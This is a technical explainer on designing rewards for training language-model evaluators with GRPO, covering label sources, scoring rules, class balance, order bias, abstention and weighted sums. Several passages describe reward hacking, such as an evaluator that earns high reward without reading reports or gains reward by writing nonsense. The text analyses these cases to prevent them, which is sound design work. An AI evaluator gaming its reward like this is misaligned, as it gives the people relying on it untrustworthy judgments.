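# Reward design for evaluator agents: combining accuracy, instruction-following and verdict terms

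## What an evaluator agent is and how a reward trains it

An evaluator agent is a language model that grades the work of other models. It reads an answer or the record of a finished task, sometimes gathers its own evidence, and returns scores, a decision such as pass or fail, or both. Papers also call it a judge, a verifier or a generative reward model. Evaluators are often trained with reinforcement learning. The evaluator grades an example, and a rule turns the quality of that grading into a number. The number is called the reward, and choosing the rule is called reward design. The training algorithm then makes behaviour that earns high rewards more likely.

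Developers use models as graders because the alternatives scale badly. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*). Older automatic metrics compare an output with a reference text or a fixed rule, which works for quiz answers but works poorly for essays. A language model can apply a written rubric to any number of essays.

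The resulting verdicts can be used to rank models on benchmarks, to choose which examples enter a training set, or to select which of several attempts a deployed system should use. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for judges of long tool-using tasks, lists the last two uses. Verdicts can also serve as the reward for training another model. *Agent-R²* (2026), for example, trains a small model to produce office documents. When the model finishes, a judge examines the pages and the recalculated spreadsheet values, compares them with reference files and scores the result against a rubric for that task. This score is the only reward, so the small model is not rewarded for fixing a fault that the judge overlooks.

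Many judges are off-the-shelf models with a grading prompt, and they are often not good enough. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for research agents, the best scores were 45.7% on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on report quality. Newer models may do better, but size alone did not help in *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges of computer-use agents. Prompted judges, from a 4-billion-parameter model up to GPT-5.4, all matched the reference labels (the trusted answers) in 68% to 70% of their verdicts. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with those labels from 69.58% to 74.08%, and a 1-billion-parameter judge's from 50.51% to 71.62%.

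Training the judge also slightly improved the agent that learned from its verdicts. When Wang and colleagues used the trained judge as the reward for one small computer-use agent, the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four tries rose from 43.93% to 47.14%. With the untrained judge, it rose to 45.71%.

### One pass or several steps

A single-pass evaluator works only from what it receives. You and colleagues write this as

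$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the graded output, $C$ is the accompanying material (a rubric, perhaps a reference answer) and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The evaluator that Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained is of this type: it reads a question and two answers, reasons in text, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10.

This fails when the decisive fact lies outside $x$ and $C$. For example, an agent may log that it saved a file when the file is empty. A multi-step evaluator can check by opening the file, and in other cases it can search for a document or run code. In the survey's notation, the evaluator has a state $s_t$ that holds everything it has found so far. It picks an action $a_t$ based on that state, receives an observation $o_t$, and updates the state. When it stops, it derives the verdict from the final state $s_T$. You et al. require at least one operation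 to obtain evidence, verify something specific, or reconsider a judgment using the findings of another check. Extra model calls or voting alone are not enough.

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a multi-step evaluator that can write and run Python before deciding, which helps it check, for example, whether a text has exactly 300 words. The VeriCUA evaluator inspects a live desktop. It lists checks, marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved, and sends the unresolved ones to a second model that clicks through the applications. If the task was to add notes to every slide, the evaluator can stop once it finds a slide without notes. On the desktop benchmark, its agreement was 74.09% without inspection and 82.00% with up to two rounds of inspection.

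But looking things up does not always help. You et al. compared five multi-step judges on three shared benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge picks the answer people prefer, and outside evidence may have little bearing on that.

### One training update

As a running example, suppose an evaluator grades short business reports. For each report, it returns an accuracy score from 1 to 5 (how correct the report is), an instruction-following score from 1 to 5 (how fully the report followed its instructions) and a pass/fail verdict. One training input is a sales summary that follows its instructions to stay under 200 words and include one table, but its total is wrong. The reference label is an accuracy score of 2, an instruction-following score of 5 and a verdict of "fail".

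The evaluator now grades this summary four times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the attempts differ. Each complete attempt, from the first word of reasoning through any tool calls to the verdict, is called a rollout. Four rollouts keep the arithmetic short; Chen and colleagues used eight per input. For now, the reward is simply 1 if the verdict matches the reference label and 0 if it does not.

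| Constructed rollout | Accuracy score | Instruction-following score | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | fail | 1 | +1 |
| B | 4 | 5 | fail | 1 | +1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | pass | 0 | −1 |
| D | 2 | 5 | pass | 0 | −1 |

The last column holds the advantage, which is how much better a rollout did than the comparison average. It sets the direction and size of the update. The formula here comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and now common in evaluator training:

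$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

$r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group of rollouts on the same input. In the example, the mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1.

The update then makes rollouts above the group average more likely and rollouts below it less likely (*COPO*, 2025). With a single score at the end, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. So the update raises the probability of everything in rollout B, including whatever reasoning led it to give a faulty report 4 out of 5 for accuracy. To limit the change, clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.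 Training then moves on to the next batch of inputs.

Because the advantage is relative, the same reward can produce a larger or smaller one depending on what the other rollouts earn. If only rollout A had reached the right verdict, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. A's advantage would be +1.73 and the others' −0.58 each. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, whether right or wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that input. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this problem for groups in which every rollout fails. Xu and colleagues filter out inputs whose rollouts all earn the same reward.

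GRPO also needs several rollouts from the same starting point, which are easy to get for a text but sometimes impossible for a live desktop, because inspecting the desktop changes it. The VeriCUA judge therefore gets one attempt per desktop state, and Wang and colleagues compare its reward with the rewards for other states in the batch.

### Three words that mislead

"Accuracy" can describe the graded output or the evaluator. Chen and colleagues tell their judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and they mean the accuracy of the answers under review. The 74.45% accuracy that *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a benchmark is how often its judge picked the right verdict. In the constructed example, an evaluator that gives the sales summary a 2 for accuracy has graded it perfectly, even though the score is low. It is safer to call the rating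 of the output an "accuracy score" and the evaluator's rate of correct verdicts "agreement". Wang and colleagues define their judge's agreement separately from the success rate of the agent it grades.

"Instruction-following" can likewise refer to the answer or to the evaluator. Xu and colleagues train on pairs of answers to prompts with checkable constraints, where the question is whether the *answer* obeyed those constraints. But their evaluator also has its own instructions. It must wrap its scores in particular tags, and on safety and general-helpfulness prompts it earns the reward for correct format only if it doesn't use its tools. An evaluator could recognise that the sales summary followed every instruction and then write "4.5 or so" where its own instructions require a whole number. Its instruction-following score would be nearly right, but its output would be unusable. A separate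 part of the reward, the format term, covers whether the evaluator follows its grading instructions.

"Dense" is the most confusing term, because authors contrast it with "sparse" in two different senses. Chen and colleagues worry that a reward for ranking two answers correctly is too sparse, so they add partial credit for scores close to the reference. Their reward still arrives only once, at the end, so it would count as sparse in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which uses the word for feedback that comes once. *On-Policy Distillation* compares such feedback to learning chess without a coach, where the result of a match doesn't show which moves lost it. Dense feedback, in this sense, grades every token. Other work combines the two senses. In *AdaRubric*, for example, Ding (2026) calls his reward signals dense and derives them from scores given at each step and separately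 for each quality dimension.

Three narrower terms avoid the muddle:

- A *sparse reward* is a single right-or-wrong score when the episode ends. The reward in the table above is one. So is the judge's true-or-false decision on a rubric criterion that *Grad2Reward* (2026) takes as its starting point.
- A *graded terminal reward* also comes only at the end but can take more than two values. It may even depend on the steps: Qian and colleagues vary the score according to whether the error began in the initial evaluation, the discussion or the final judgment.
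- A *per-step reward* attaches feedback to individual steps before the end. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* tried on mathematics, a separate model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. Two tokens in the same rollout can then get different advantages.

### Too little information, or too many ways to earn

A reward for matching the pass/fail label carries at most one bit of information, however long the rollout. If passes and failures are equally common, an evaluator that guesses earns the reward half the time.

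A correct verdict can also hide bad judgment. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke human graders' explanations into separate reasons and measured how many of them a model's own explanation recovered. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. One case asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both models preferred the right set, so a verdict-only reward would have given both the full reward. However, o3 checked the lengths and noticed a missing product name, while o3-mini praised the emojis and accepted the label "Under 100 Characters" without checking it.

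The Qwen team behind that study calls this "deceptive alignment", an unfortunate label because nothing in the experiment requires an intention to deceive. But the team's training results support the practical point. Evaluators trained with a reward that multiplied verdict correctness by overlap with the human reasons beat those trained on verdicts alone by 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by training judges to prefer the better-justified of two correct verdicts.

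There is a good case for adding terms, or further components, to the reward, but each one also gives the evaluator another way to increase its reward. In a small ablation by Chen and colleagues, removing the terms for score closeness and confidence lowered F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 75.05 to 70.36. Adding a small bonus for longer reasoning lowered it to 71.34. Agreement stayed at 78.28% with the length bonus, so the drop in F1 would not have been visible from agreement alone.

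The constructed example shows how a sensible-looking reward term can have an unintended effect. If the reward adds half a point for an accuracy score that matches the reference exactly, rollouts A to D earn 1.5, 1, 0 and 0.5, and their advantages become +1.34, +0.45, −1.34 and −0.45. A now ranks above B, which is an improvement, but D, which passed a report it should have failed, gets less than half its former penalty.

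The problem is worse on a harder input. Suppose all four rollouts wrongly pass the report and only one gives the right accuracy score. Under the verdict-only reward, this group had no effect. With the extra half point, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, and dividing by the small standard deviation gives the last rollout an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct verdict received earlier. (Algorithms that normalise each term separately change this arithmetic.) The update therefore reinforces that rollout's wrong verdict along with its correct reading of the figures. If the evaluator can get the half point without reading the figures, for example because most faulty reports in the training set have an accuracy score of 2, it can raise its reward without judging any better. Researchers call this gaming or reward hacking.

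## Scoring each part of an evaluation against a reference

To reward either of the constructed evaluator's scores or its verdict, the designer needs a reference label and a rule that turns the comparison between output and label into a number. The labels come first because training moves the evaluator's outputs toward them, including any that are wrong.

### Where the labels come from

A script can add up the sales figures and find that the sales summary's total is wrong, but it can't determine whether a wrong total deserves a 2 or a 1. Someone has to settle that in a rubric, perhaps with a rule that a wrong headline figure caps the accuracy score at 2. A script can't check other claims, such as the claim that late deliveries caused a slow March. For those, the designer needs an answer prepared in advance or an expert who knows the business. Human preferences are often cheaper to collect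 and can label a pairwise verdict (which of two outputs is better), but they can't label a score, because someone who prefers one summary to another has not said whether the better one is a 3 or a 5.

Labels can also be synthetic. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 labelled pairs without human annotators for *J1*, presented at ICLR 2026. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer in each pair is one that missed the known solution. For 17,000 real user prompts, a model wrote a distorted version of each prompt and answered that instead, and the team labelled that answer as worse. Such labels are cheap, but some will be wrong, because an answer to a slightly distorted prompt can still be a good answer to the original.

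How much damage a wrong label does depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose a share $e$ of the pass/fail labels is wrong at random. An evaluator whose verdicts are truly right with probability $p$ then expects a reward of

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a right verdict gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one gets 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, which slows learning, but right verdicts still get more reward. Systematic errors are worse because the evaluator learns to repeat them. If the annotators never open the spreadsheet and pass every summary with a tidy table, the evaluator loses reward each time it catches a wrong total in one of those summaries, so it learns to pass them too.

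An overall error rate is therefore not enough to judge a label source. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to mark rubric criteria as met or not met, raising its accuracy from 86.3% to 93.2%. The model is a good source of labels if the remaining 6.8% of errors are scattered across criteria, but if they fall mostly on one kind of criterion, an evaluator trained on those labels will be unreliable on that kind.

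Errors can also spread between fields. If the designer derives the verdict label from the accuracy label, say by failing every report that scores 2 or below, an annotator who mistakenly gives a 2 makes both labels wrong.

### Splitting an instruction into checks

The usual way to score instruction-following is to split the instructions into atomic constraints, each a single requirement that the output either meets or doesn't. The sales summary has two constraints, the word limit and the table, and code can check both. If the instructions had also asked for a tone suited to the company's board, a model or a person would have to judge that.

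*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) calls constraints on length, format and keywords "hard" and all others, such as style, "soft". It compares checkers on pairs of answers in which one follows the instructions better. Where the worse answer broke only hard constraints, generated code picked the better answer 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, 31.5%. The model was especially poor at checking length and keywords, which require counting. Where the worse answer broke only soft constraints, code scored 13.2% and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Using code for hard constraints and the model for soft ones gave 58.1% overall. Scores can fall below 50% presumably because a checker that finds the same result for both answers hasn't picked either.

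VerIF, the resulting system, rewards the model that wrote the answer, as do the other two systems described below. An evaluator's designer can reuse their checks, but copying their rewards unchanged would reward the evaluator for the quality of the writer's work. On the sales summary, both hard checks succeed, and VerIF would reward the writer for that. The evaluator should earn its reward for reporting the success, and if the summary ran to 250 words, it should earn the same reward for reporting the failure.

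Despite that difference, VerIF's training results are a useful warning about narrow labels. Its reward is the average of two scores, each 0 or 1, for whether the answer meets all its hard constraints and whether it meets all its soft ones. Peng and colleagues used this reward to train a model that had scored 68.4% on IFEval, which tests constraints that code can check, and 63% on CFBench, which covers a wider range.

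| Checks used in training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B for everything | 81.7% | 70% |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints only | 76.2% | 73% |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7% | 59% |

Training with code checks alone left the model worse on the broader test than it was before training. About 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, so this reward did not cover most of them. Similarly, an evaluator whose instruction-following labels cover only word counts and tables is not rewarded for checking other constraints. Leaving out the hard checks, however, did not hurt performance on CFBench.

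Good labels are also easier to get when training an evaluator. VerIF has to check fresh answers at every training step, and in one configuration the checks by QwQ-32B took about 180 seconds per batch, roughly 80% of the step. An evaluator can instead train on a fixed set of reports, so the designer can run the checks once, use a slow, thorough checker, and send the doubtful cases to a person.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) points out that criteria can be split too finely. Each of its prompts has 10 to 40 expert-written criteria, with a median of 19, and each criterion is meant to cover the smallest *meaningful* unit instead of the smallest possible one. Suppose a rubric for the sales summary had separate criteria for stating a total, giving it in dollars, rounding it to the nearest thousand and getting it right. A wrong total in the right format would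 meet three of the four. A single criterion that states the correct total avoids this, and the checker doesn't have to work out the answer itself.

Criteria can also fail to reflect what the user wanted. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish economics article. Criteria based on the literal request would favour beginner vocabulary lists. The rubric writers therefore restate the user's intent in their own words before writing any criteria.

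The writer then tests each criterion on the model that will apply it. The writer grades a reference answer by hand and compares that grade with the model's. If the two disagree and the wording is ambiguous, the writer rewrites the criterion. The writer then edits the answer so that the correct judgment flips, and confirms that the model's judgment flips too. For example, one criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the model counted "his heart" as a violation. The writer fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. This procedure applies directly to evaluator training, where an ambiguous criterion would otherwise produce a wrong label.

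If a checker is right on 95% of criteria and its errors are independent, it gets all 19 right only 38% of the time ($0.95^{19}$), so a label that requires every criterion to hold is unreliable. The share of criteria met is more reliable, since one wrong check changes it by only about five percentage points. To put the share $f$ on the example's scale, a designer could use $1 + 4f$, so that a report meeting three of four constraints gets a 4. This formula weights every constraint equally, though the client may consider some more important than others.

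Mehta and colleagues used the share of criteria met as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter model. After training on about 900 prompts, the share it met on held-out prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. The model also gained 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two outside benchmarks with their own graders, which is better evidence that the criteria measured something real. However, these results come from a single training run. The paper also comes from Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, so its preference for human-written rubrics over model-written ones deserves some caution. The paper does cite outside work that found a gap of roughly 27 points in accuracy between the two kinds of rubric when the same judge applied them.

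Many tasks need several kinds of evidence at once, such as a rubric, a known answer, a list of constraints and a piece of code. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge a library of such resources and a procedure for choosing among them. For each criterion, the judge records what it observed and whether the criterion is satisfied, violated or uncertain. This is useful for producing labels because somebody can trace a label that looks wrong to the check that caused it.

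The procedure seems to matter more than the resources. In the Skill-RM experiments, pasting the resources into the prompt lowered the judge's average on three benchmarks from 83.9 to 81.0. With the procedure, the average rose to 86.2, and adding evidence specific to each example raised it to 89.1. But as a reward for training an instruction-following model, Skill-RM only narrowly beat VerIF, averaging 45.9 to VerIF's 44.7 over three tests.

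### How much a near miss should earn

Once the sales summary has an accuracy label of 2, the designer must decide what an answer of 3 is worth. Three simple rules, for an answer $s$ and a reference $y$ on the 1-to-5 scale, are

$$1 - \frac{|s-y|}{4}, \qquad 1 - \frac{(s-y)^2}{16}, \qquad \mathbb{1}[s=y]$$

The three scoring rules are absolute error, squared error and exact match (1 if the scores are equal, otherwise 0). The table shows the average reward under each rule if the reference scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5.

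| Constructed evaluator | Absolute error | Squared error | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.20 |
| Picks a score at random | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Exact half the time, otherwise off by one | 0.875 | 0.969 | 0.50 |

An evaluator that never reads the report gets 0.875 under squared error, which looks excellent on a training chart. GRPO subtracts the group average, so the high baseline is not a problem by itself, but the small differences between scores are. On the sales summary, moving from a default 3 to the correct 2 gains 0.25 under absolute error, 0.0625 under squared error and 1 under exact match. A gain of 0.0625 has little effect next to a verdict term worth 0 or 1.

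Exact match separates the evaluators best, but it is harsh when the labels are uncertain. The last row of the table also describes a perfect evaluator whose reference labels are off by one point half the time. Under exact match, this evaluator loses half its reward because of the label errors. Exact match also gives no reward for reducing an error from four points to one, so an evaluator that starts far from the labels gets little help improving.

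The rules also reward different answers when the evaluator is unsure. Suppose the evaluator sees a 45% chance that a report's total is right, which would make the label 5. It sees a 40% chance that the total is wrong and the label is 1, and a 15% chance that the total is wrong and the label is 2.

- Under exact match, the expected reward of an answer is the probability that it is the label. The best answer is the mode, the single most likely label, which here is 5 (expected reward 0.45).
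- Under absolute error, raising the answer by one point costs a quarter-point of reward for every label at or below the current answer and gains the same for every label above it. Raising it pays until half the probability lies at or below the answer. The best answer is therefore the median, which is 2 (expected reward 0.56).
- Under squared error, the expected loss is smallest at the mean, as setting the derivative $2(s - \mathbb{E}[y])$ to zero shows. The mean is 2.95, so the best whole number is 3 (expected reward 0.78).

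Depending on the scoring rule, the same beliefs about a report can lead the evaluator to answer 5, 2 or 3, even though it is sure that 3 is wrong. The designer may still want the 3 if the scores will be averaged over hundreds of reports to compare two writing models. Squared error is the natural choice there, because answers near the mean keep the average accurate. But if each score decides what happens to one report, a 3 that means "either excellent or badly wrong" will mislead whoever reads it. Absolute error is a reasonable default between the two, as long as the designer remembers how well an evaluator can do under it by always answering 3.

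### Verdicts when most reports pass

A verdict is either right or wrong, so there are no near misses to score, but unequal class frequencies can distort the reward. If 90% of the business reports in the training set deserve a pass, an evaluator that passes everything earns 0.90 on average. The usual correction is class-balanced credit, which gives a larger reward for a correct verdict on the rarer class. Dividing the reward by twice the class frequency makes a correct pass worth about 0.56 and a correct fail worth 5. An evaluator that passes everything or fails everything then earns 0.5 on average, while a perfect evaluator earns 1.

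Under GRPO, class weights on the verdict have no effect when the verdict is the only reward term. All the rollouts in a group grade the same report, so they share one reference label and one weight. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying every reward by 5 leaves the advantages unchanged. A designer can get the intended effect by showing the evaluator equal numbers of passing and failing reports, or by applying the weight after normalisation.

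Balancing also has a drawback. With the original frequencies, the evaluator should say "fail" when a report is more than 50% likely to be bad, but balanced credit lowers that threshold to 10%. Suppose the balanced evaluator catches 80% of bad reports and wrongly fails 20% of good ones. In 1,000 new reports, of which 100 are bad, it correctly fails 80 and wrongly fails 180, so about 69% of its "fail" verdicts are mistakes. Its agreement is 80%, lower than the 90% it would get by passing everything. This can be worthwhile for a screening tool that passes suspicious reports to a person, but probably isn't for an evaluator that rejects reports automatically. The balance should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is relative to the other.

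When human graders find two outputs in a pairwise comparison equally good, forcing a winner makes the reference label arbitrary. Giving half credit to either choice avoids this, but every rollout that picks a winner then earns the same 0.5, so the group provides no training signal. Dropping tied pairs has much the same effect and uses less computation. If the evaluator will encounter real ties in use, "tie" has to be a permitted verdict with its own reference labels. It then becomes a third class, often a rare one, with the balance problem just described.

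### Rewarding the same verdict in both orders

Evaluators that compare two answers often favour the first or the second because of its position. Rewarding only correct verdicts still gives a biased evaluator partial credit. If the better answer comes first half the time, an evaluator that always picks the first answer averages a reward of 0.5.

The J1 method addresses position bias in both the training data and the reward. Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair of answers in the same training batch. Their correctness reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while their consistency reward is 1 only if the verdict is right in both orders. Under the consistency reward, an evaluator that always picks the first answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random averages 0.25. If the reward required only consistency, an evaluator that always chose the longer answer would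 get full marks.

They also trained a pointwise version, which avoids order bias by scoring one answer at a time from 0 to 10. Training uses no reference scores. The two answers in a pair are scored separately, and the reward is 1 if the better answer gets the higher score. Preference labels can therefore be used to train a scorer, but it learns only the ranking. Scores of 3 and 4 get the same reward as 8 and 9, so this method could not teach the evaluator in the running example that a wrong total means a 2.

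The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter evaluator on PPE Correctness (12,700 pairs with checkable answers) and JudgeBench (350 harder pairs). "Flips or ties" is the share of pairs where the verdict changed with the order of the answers or, for pointwise scoring, where both answers got the same score.

| J1, 8 billion parameters | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: flips or ties | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flips or ties |
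|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untrained | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Pairwise, one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Pairwise, both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
| Pointwise, trained | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |

On PPE Correctness, the consistency reward reduced flips, while training on both orders had no effect on them. The reward lowered agreement in any single order by less than one point. Almost none of the improvement would have shown up in agreement measured in only one order.

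Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. In another comparison, Whitehouse and colleagues gave wrong verdicts a negative reward instead of 0. This should change nothing under GRPO's formula, because the group's mean and standard deviation shift with the rewards and leave every advantage the same. Yet results fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on one benchmark and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. Unless J1 handled some outputs, such as unparseable ones, separately, those differences are variation between training runs. The consistency reward's 3.4-point gain on JudgeBench is about the same size, so it is weak evidence. The eight-point drop in flips on the much larger PPE Correctness set is more convincing.

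Pointwise scoring has the best figures in the table, but part of its lead existed before training. The untrained model already judged 42.9% of the PPE pairs correctly when it scored answers separately. The lead also shrinks with model size, and at 70 billion parameters, pointwise and pairwise evaluators both got 60.0% on JudgeBench. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on both formats did better on PPE Correctness than models trained on either alone, judging 70.6% of pairs correctly when it scored answers separately and 67.0% when it compared them. Order bias doesn't arise for the business-report evaluator, which sees one report at a time, but its five whole-number scores would produce many more ties than J1's scale if someone used them to choose between two reports.

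### When there is no usable answer

Sometimes an evaluator can't reach a verdict, for instance because the spreadsheet behind a report won't open. Letting it abstain is sensible if a person will pick up the case, but the reward then has to assign a value to abstaining. Suppose a right verdict scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $c$. Abstaining gives a higher expected reward whenever the evaluator's chance of being right is below $c$. With two possible verdicts that chance is never below 50%, so any $c$ under 0.5 should make abstention pointless. If $c$ is 0.7, an evaluator that agrees with the labels 70% of the time would score as much by abstaining on everything as by always giving a verdict.

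That calculation describes average rewards, and its conclusion may not hold on hard inputs under GRPO. If three rollouts give the wrong verdict and the fourth abstains for a credit of only 0.1, the abstention gets as large an advantage as a lone correct verdict would. Even a tiny credit can therefore teach the evaluator to abstain on difficult reports. VeriCUA's reward instead penalises unresolved verdicts. With either approach, the designer should track how often the evaluator abstains and on which inputs.

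If a label source such as Skill-RM marks a criterion as uncertain, it is safer to leave the criterion out of the score or send it to an expert. Counting it as "violated" would assign a label that the source did not provide.

Designers should not treat unparseable output as abstention. They also should not drop such rollouts from the group, because the evaluator could then escape a bad score by writing nonsense. A reward of 0 penalizes an unparseable rollout when another rollout is right, but when every readable rollout is wrong, the unparseable one scores no worse than the others. A negative reward fixes this but can also reinforce wrong verdicts. If three wrong verdicts earn 0 and the unparseable output earns −1, each wrong verdict gets an advantage of +0.58, and training makes it more likely.

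Most format errors are easier to remove before reinforcement learning starts. In Think-with-Rubrics, the model had to write a rubric and then an answer inside set tags, and about 20% of outputs broke the format at first. Yu and colleagues fixed this mainly with supervised training on examples from a stronger model, and during reinforcement learning they gave no format reward to output that their parser couldn't read. Whitehouse and colleagues tried a format reward for J1's reasoning tags and saw no noticeable benefit. A format reward seems worth having when the output format is complicated and the model often gets it wrong, and close to useless otherwise.

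The parser needs to be strict. If the reference score is 5 and the evaluator answers 6, the absolute-error formula gives a reward of 0.75 for a score that isn't on the scale. A parser that fills in "fail" when the verdict is missing rewards the evaluator for a verdict it never gave on every report that should fail. If the evaluator writes "4.5 or so" for instruction-following but gives a valid accuracy score and verdict, the designer can either give that field zero reward or reject the whole answer. Zeroing the field keeps the training signal from the other two. Rejecting the whole answer makes sense if the software that will use the evaluator would discard the whole record.

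## Combining the parts into one number

Each rollout of the constructed business-report evaluator now has three results. The values $a$ and $f$ measure how close its accuracy and instruction-following scores are to their reference labels. With absolute-error scoring, both range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The verdict result $v$ is 1 if the verdict matches its label and 0 otherwise. GRPO needs a single reward per rollout, so the designer has to decide how far success on one part can make up for failure on another.

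### Weighted sums and the evaluator that reads nothing

Most designers would start with a weighted sum:

$$R = w_a a + w_f f + w_v v$$

A weighted sum rewards improvement in any part and assumes that a gain on one part can offset a loss on another at a fixed rate. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for accuracy, 0.3 for instruction-following and 0.3 for the verdict. One point of error in the accuracy score then lowers the reward by 0.1 and a wrong verdict lowers it by 0.3, so a three-point accuracy error counts as much as a wrong verdict. Expressing the weights as a trade is a useful check because the people who will use the evaluator can probably say whether they would accept it, while few of them will have a view on whether accuracy deserves 0.4 or 0.35.

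Now suppose that 70% of the reports deserve a pass and that the reference scores run evenly from 1 to 5. An evaluator that reads nothing and always answers "3, 3, pass" averages 0.70 on each score and 0.70 on the verdict, so it earns

$$0.4(0.70) + 0.3(0.70) + 0.3(0.70) = 0.70$$

A second evaluator, which does read the reports, is off by one on half its scores, exact on the other half, and right on 80% of its verdicts. It earns $0.4(0.875) + 0.3(0.875) + 0.3(0.80)$, or about 0.85. An evaluator learning to read the reports could therefore produce a training chart that rises from 0.70 to 0.85, which would look the same as a good evaluator getting slightly better.

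Changing the weights doesn't lower the baseline, because all three terms average 0.70 and any weights that add up to 1 give the same total. With real labels the baseline may well be higher, since scores tend to cluster. If 40% of the reference scores are 4, 25% are 5, 20% are 3, 10% are 2 and 5% are 1, always answering 4 averages 0.80 on a score, and "4, 4, pass" earns 0.77. The best constant answer is worth working out from the actual label frequencies before training.

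Subtracting 0.70 from the reward, so that an agent that reads nothing earns zero, makes the chart easier to read but doesn't change training, because GRPO subtracts the group average, which falls by the same 0.70. Subtracting a constant from only one term of the sum doesn't change training either, since every rollout's reward still falls by the same amount.

Some similar-looking corrections do change the incentive. Rescaling the accuracy term to $(a - 0.7)/0.3$, so that 0 means "no better than a constant" and 1 means "perfect", more than triples its weight. Cutting it off at zero, as in $\max(0, a - 0.7)$, gives 0.3 for an exact score, 0.05 for a score one point off and nothing for anything worse, which is close to rewarding only exact matches. Subtracting 0.70 from readable answers but leaving unreadable ones at 0 gives a readable answer worth 0.60 a reward of −0.10, less than an unreadable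 answer gets.

### When a right verdict always wins

Suppose a report has the reference label "5, 5, pass". An evaluator that answers "5, 5, fail" gets both scores right but the verdict wrong, and it earns 0.70. One that answers "1, 1, pass" gets the verdict right but both scores far off, and it earns only 0.30. A wrong verdict can also earn more than a right one when the scores are less extreme. On the sales summary, whose label is "2, 5, fail", the answer "2, 5, pass" earns 0.70 and the answer "4, 3, fail" earns 0.65. This ranking is wrong if the verdict determines whether a client receives the report.

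The condition for avoiding this is short. The least that a right verdict can earn is $w_v$, when both scores are as far off as possible. The most that a wrong verdict can earn is $w_a + w_f$, when both scores are exact. A right verdict always earns more if

$$w_v > w_a + w_f$$

With more terms, the verdict's weight must exceed the sum of all the other weights. This holds for terms that run from 0 to 1. For other ranges, the designer should first multiply each weight by the difference between the term's highest and lowest values.

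Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 satisfy the condition but weaken the incentive to score the reports well. The evaluator that reads the reports now earns 0.83 against the same baseline of 0.70, because most of its advantage over the constant answer comes from its scores.

The reward that Chen and colleagues used to train JudgeLRM, which scores two answers from 1 to 10, has a dominant verdict of this kind. It adds four terms:

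| JudgeLRM term | Value |
|---|---|
| Format | 1.0 if all tags are correct and in order; −0.5 if a score is off the scale; −1.0 for severe errors |
| Ranking | 2.0 if the scores order the two answers as the reference does; −1.5 otherwise |
| Closeness | 1.0 if both scores are exact; 0.6 if the ranking is right and the errors add up to at most 2; 0 otherwise |
| Confidence | 0.2 if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as in the reference; 0 otherwise |

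The ranking term moves the reward by 3.5 and the other three together can move it by 3.2, so the condition holds narrowly. In practice the margin is wider, because an answer with the wrong ranking gets nothing for closeness or confidence. A well-formatted answer gets between 3.0 and 4.2 if the ranking is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. Under GRPO, a ranking term that gives 3.5 for a right ranking and 0 for a wrong one would have the same effect, so the −1.5 is not an extra punishment.

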